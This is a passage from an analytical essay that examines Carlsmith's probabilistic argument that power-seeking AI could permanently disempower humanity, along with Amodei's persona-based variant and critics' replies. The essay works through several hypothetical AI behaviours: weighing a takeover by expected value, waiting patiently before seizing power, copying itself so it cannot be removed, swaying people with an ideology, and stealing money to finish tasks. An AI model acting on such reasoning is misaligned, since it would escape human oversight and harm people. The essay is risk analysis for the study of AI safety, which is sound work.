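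- *inhibition*, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying;
- its estimate of the probability of success; and
- *failed-takeover aversion*, or how much it dislikes the result of trying and failing.

Whether an agent wants to take over depends partly on how it could do so. Someone might accept a peaceful and prosperous kingdom as a gift but not want to rule it if they first had to destroy it with nuclear weapons. It also depends on allies, because an AI that needs help from AIs with different goals should expect a smaller share of the power for its own goals.

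An AI with several motives is likely to have more to lose from a failed takeover. Carlsmith illustrates this with a person who wants both a week with their family and a single paperclip. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the week is worth 10 to this person and the paperclip 1. If they stay at home, they get the week and a 99.99 per cent chance of the paperclip, for an expected value of 10.9999. If they attempt a takeover and fail, they lose both.

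| Takeover available | Expected value of trying |
|---|---|
| Takes a month away from home and always succeeds | 1 |
| Takes an afternoon and succeeds 99 per cent of the time | 10.89 |
| Takes an afternoon and always succeeds | 11 |

Only the last takeover is better than staying at home, by 0.0001. If the agent wanted only the paperclip, a takeover that was sure to succeed would be worth it even if it took a month. Mixed motives therefore weaken the argument considerably, except when a takeover is so quick and safe that the agent gives up nothing else. Carlsmith says that classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on this case, since they assume that some AIs will be able to take over very easily and by many routes. He thinks the situation would be extremely frightening if this were true. He suspects that many sceptics really doubt this assumption about capability, and would worry much more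 if they accepted it.

The calculation also assumes that the motives that make power unattractive are active at the moment of choice, which context-dependent values do not guarantee.

One commenter on the essay objects that even an AI with values quite different from ours might do better without a takeover. It could sell its labour lawfully and buy an enormous number of paperclips, whereas war is expensive and risky, and other AIs would have reasons to resist. Another replies that a takeover need not be violent or illegal, since AIs could win people over with a new ideology or lobby for the right to build factories that slowly make the planet uninhabitable. A third expects the best peaceful option to be worth almost nothing to an AI that shares none of our values, because people could not credibly promise it a share of the future. All three assume an AI that compares whole futures, so the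 exchange has little bearing on systems whose objectives end when a task is done.

But the fourth premise could be true without any system attempting a takeover. It requires deployed systems to do more than a trillion dollars of damage in total by seeking power, which Carlsmith says is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If the average incident cost ten million dollars, it would take 100,000 of them. Many agents with short objectives could cause that much damage, each stealing money or breaking into computers to finish its own task. The same five factors would apply, but a small theft is much more likely to succeed than a takeover and involves fewer steps, so execution coherence matters less.

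Two of the reasons Carlsmith gives for his 35 per cent doubt depend on what kind of goals the systems have. One is that systems may have short time horizons, which would limit the damage from each incident. The other is that people will probably see smaller failures first and respond to them. Systems that seek power erratically would give more warnings than patient ones that wait for a good opportunity. But he is pessimistic about whether companies and governments will cooperate well enough to act on the warnings. If AI goals are short-term and variable, the premise amounts to a prediction that people will keep using systems that repeatedly cause expensive failures.

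### Power-seeking without a single goal

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei defends a version of the worry that does not need a single coherent goal. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei thinks predictions of inevitable doom mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He argues that one of the argument's hidden assumptions is that an AI will be obsessed with a single narrow goal and will pursue it by cleanly calculating consequences. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically far more complex. In his account, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the huge amount of human writing it learns from, and later training mostly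 selects among them instead of giving the model a new goal. He still regards power-seeking as a real risk, based on a version of the argument he considers more moderate and more robust.

On this view, a model could seek power because the character it has taken on does so, as a villain in a novel might, without reasoning that power would serve some further objective. Carlsmith mentions systems that value power for its own sake but sets them aside in his report. Such a system would still count towards his fourth premise, because the problem would be its objectives. It would not need coherent preferences, and its objectives would stay constant for as long as it kept the character. But the argument would lose its generality, because instrumental convergence is supposed to apply to almost any objective, whereas this version depends on how common power-hungry characters are in the training text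 and on whether later training selects one of them.

One critic calls Amodei's version an overly detailed story about the failures that Anthropic is best prepared to catch. The critic argues that power-seeking is a general fact about effective agents, visible in markets, biology and war, and that present models don't show it, because they aren't yet very powerful. On this view, an AI that never tended to seek power would be too weak for what people want to do with it. Even if someone built a powerful AI without that tendency, someone else could fairly easily build a stronger one that did seek power.

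A reader answered with the example of a programming agent. It might understand that taking over the world would raise its chances of finishing a piece of software and still not try, because training shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code exists. People often find an argument logically sound and remain unmoved by it. The critic replied that consequentialist reasoning is so generally powerful that facts about present training do not matter much, and that we should study it in cut-throat competition, where success has no upper limit.

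The critic's argument is better evidence about what somebody could build than about what companies will build and deploy. Carlsmith's premises concern deployed systems, so the possibility of a stronger and more ruthless AI supports them only if somebody has a reason to make it. Competition might provide that reason, but as the reader pointed out, an argument from people's incentives to be reckless is separate from the claim that any capable AI will want power. The reader also conceded that the programming example alone was not strong enough to justify building very advanced AI.

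### Premises 5 and 6: keeping power for good

The fifth premise is much stronger than the fourth, because it requires the power-seeking to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith gives it 40 per cent and does not think serious failures would automatically grow into this. After a major incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or agree on bans. He notes that accidents led several countries to build fewer nuclear power stations, and that people have largely avoided human cloning.

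Lasting goals would help AI systems defeat such responses. A patient system might behave well for years after its release and seek power only when other failures had weakened society enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Waiting like this requires constancy, a long horizon and considerable execution coherence. A system with a short-term objective has less reason to keep power once its task is over, which gives people a chance to take it back.

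The value of this chance depends on how often people succeed. Suppose AI systems control a country's electricity supply, and each system stops trying to keep control after a month. Each time, people regain control with some probability, and otherwise another AI takes over.

| Chance that people regain control at each change | AI still in control after 2 years | AI still in control after 20 years |
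|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | Almost never |
| 1% | 79% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% |

Permanent disempowerment is therefore possible even if no AI wants to keep power permanently, but only if people almost always fail to use the gaps. That might happen if AI systems became so much more capable than people that other AIs filled each gap immediately. It might also happen if no system ever had to give up power. Carlsmith mentions an AI that copies itself so widely that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. A computer virus can persist this way without wanting anything, so an AI that copied itself might persist without constant goals. But persisting doesn't by itself give a program control of the world, and Carlsmith also considers cases where people end up sharing power with AI systems they cannot remove.

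The sixth premise is about what disempowerment would mean for the future, so it doesn't require the systems to have coherent goals. It does depend somewhat on their values. Carlsmith allows that someone could be optimistic about a future run by AI, for instance because the systems would be partly aligned with us or would have good lives. Critics who expect AI to have a messy mixture of humanlike values have more reason for this optimism than people who expect a paperclip maximiser. But these critics also have less idea what the systems would do, since having power would put the systems in a situation unlike their training. Carlsmith gives the premise 95 per cent because people would not have chosen this future and because he doubts it would be good, and he says he had not thought about the figure very much.

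### What happens to the probability?

Multiplying the 2021 figures gives the overall estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent.

If the objection about coherence persuaded someone to halve the probability of the fourth premise, from 65 to 32.5 per cent, the total would also halve, to about 2.6 per cent. Halving is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much the objection should change the fourth premise's probability. Halving the probability of any other premise would have the same effect on the total.

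The probabilities in Carlsmith's six-premise argument are conditional, so changing one can change the next. His figures imply that out of 1,000 cases in which the first three premises hold, the fourth holds in 650, and 260 of those end in permanent disempowerment. A critic who halves the probability of the fourth premise rules out 325 of the 650. These will mostly be cases in which the systems had short or changeable objectives, which were never very likely to end in permanent disempowerment. If they included only 65 of the 260, then 195 of the remaining 325 cases still end that way, and the probability of the fifth premise rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

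| Assumption | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 2021 figures | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Premise 4 halved | 40% | 32.5% | 40% | 2.6% |
| Premise 4 halved, premise 5 adjusted | 40% | 32.5% | 60% | 3.9% |
| Premises 3, 4 and 5 all halved | 20% | 32.5% | 20% | 0.6% |

The last row probably counts the same doubt more than once. Someone who halves the probability of the third premise because they expect AI goals to be short-lived is already assuming that goals last longer in the cases where the premise holds. They should therefore cut the fourth and fifth premises by less.

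Halving the total is also a modest change compared with Carlsmith's own uncertainty. He reports that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he used low and high figures for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In 2022 he revised his estimate to more than 10 per cent without giving new figures for each premise, but half of that total would still be more than 5 per cent.

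The six premises also don't cover every way AI could disempower people by seeking power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't strictly fit, such as power-seeking by systems that aren't APS systems. An objection to his definition wouldn't change that addition.
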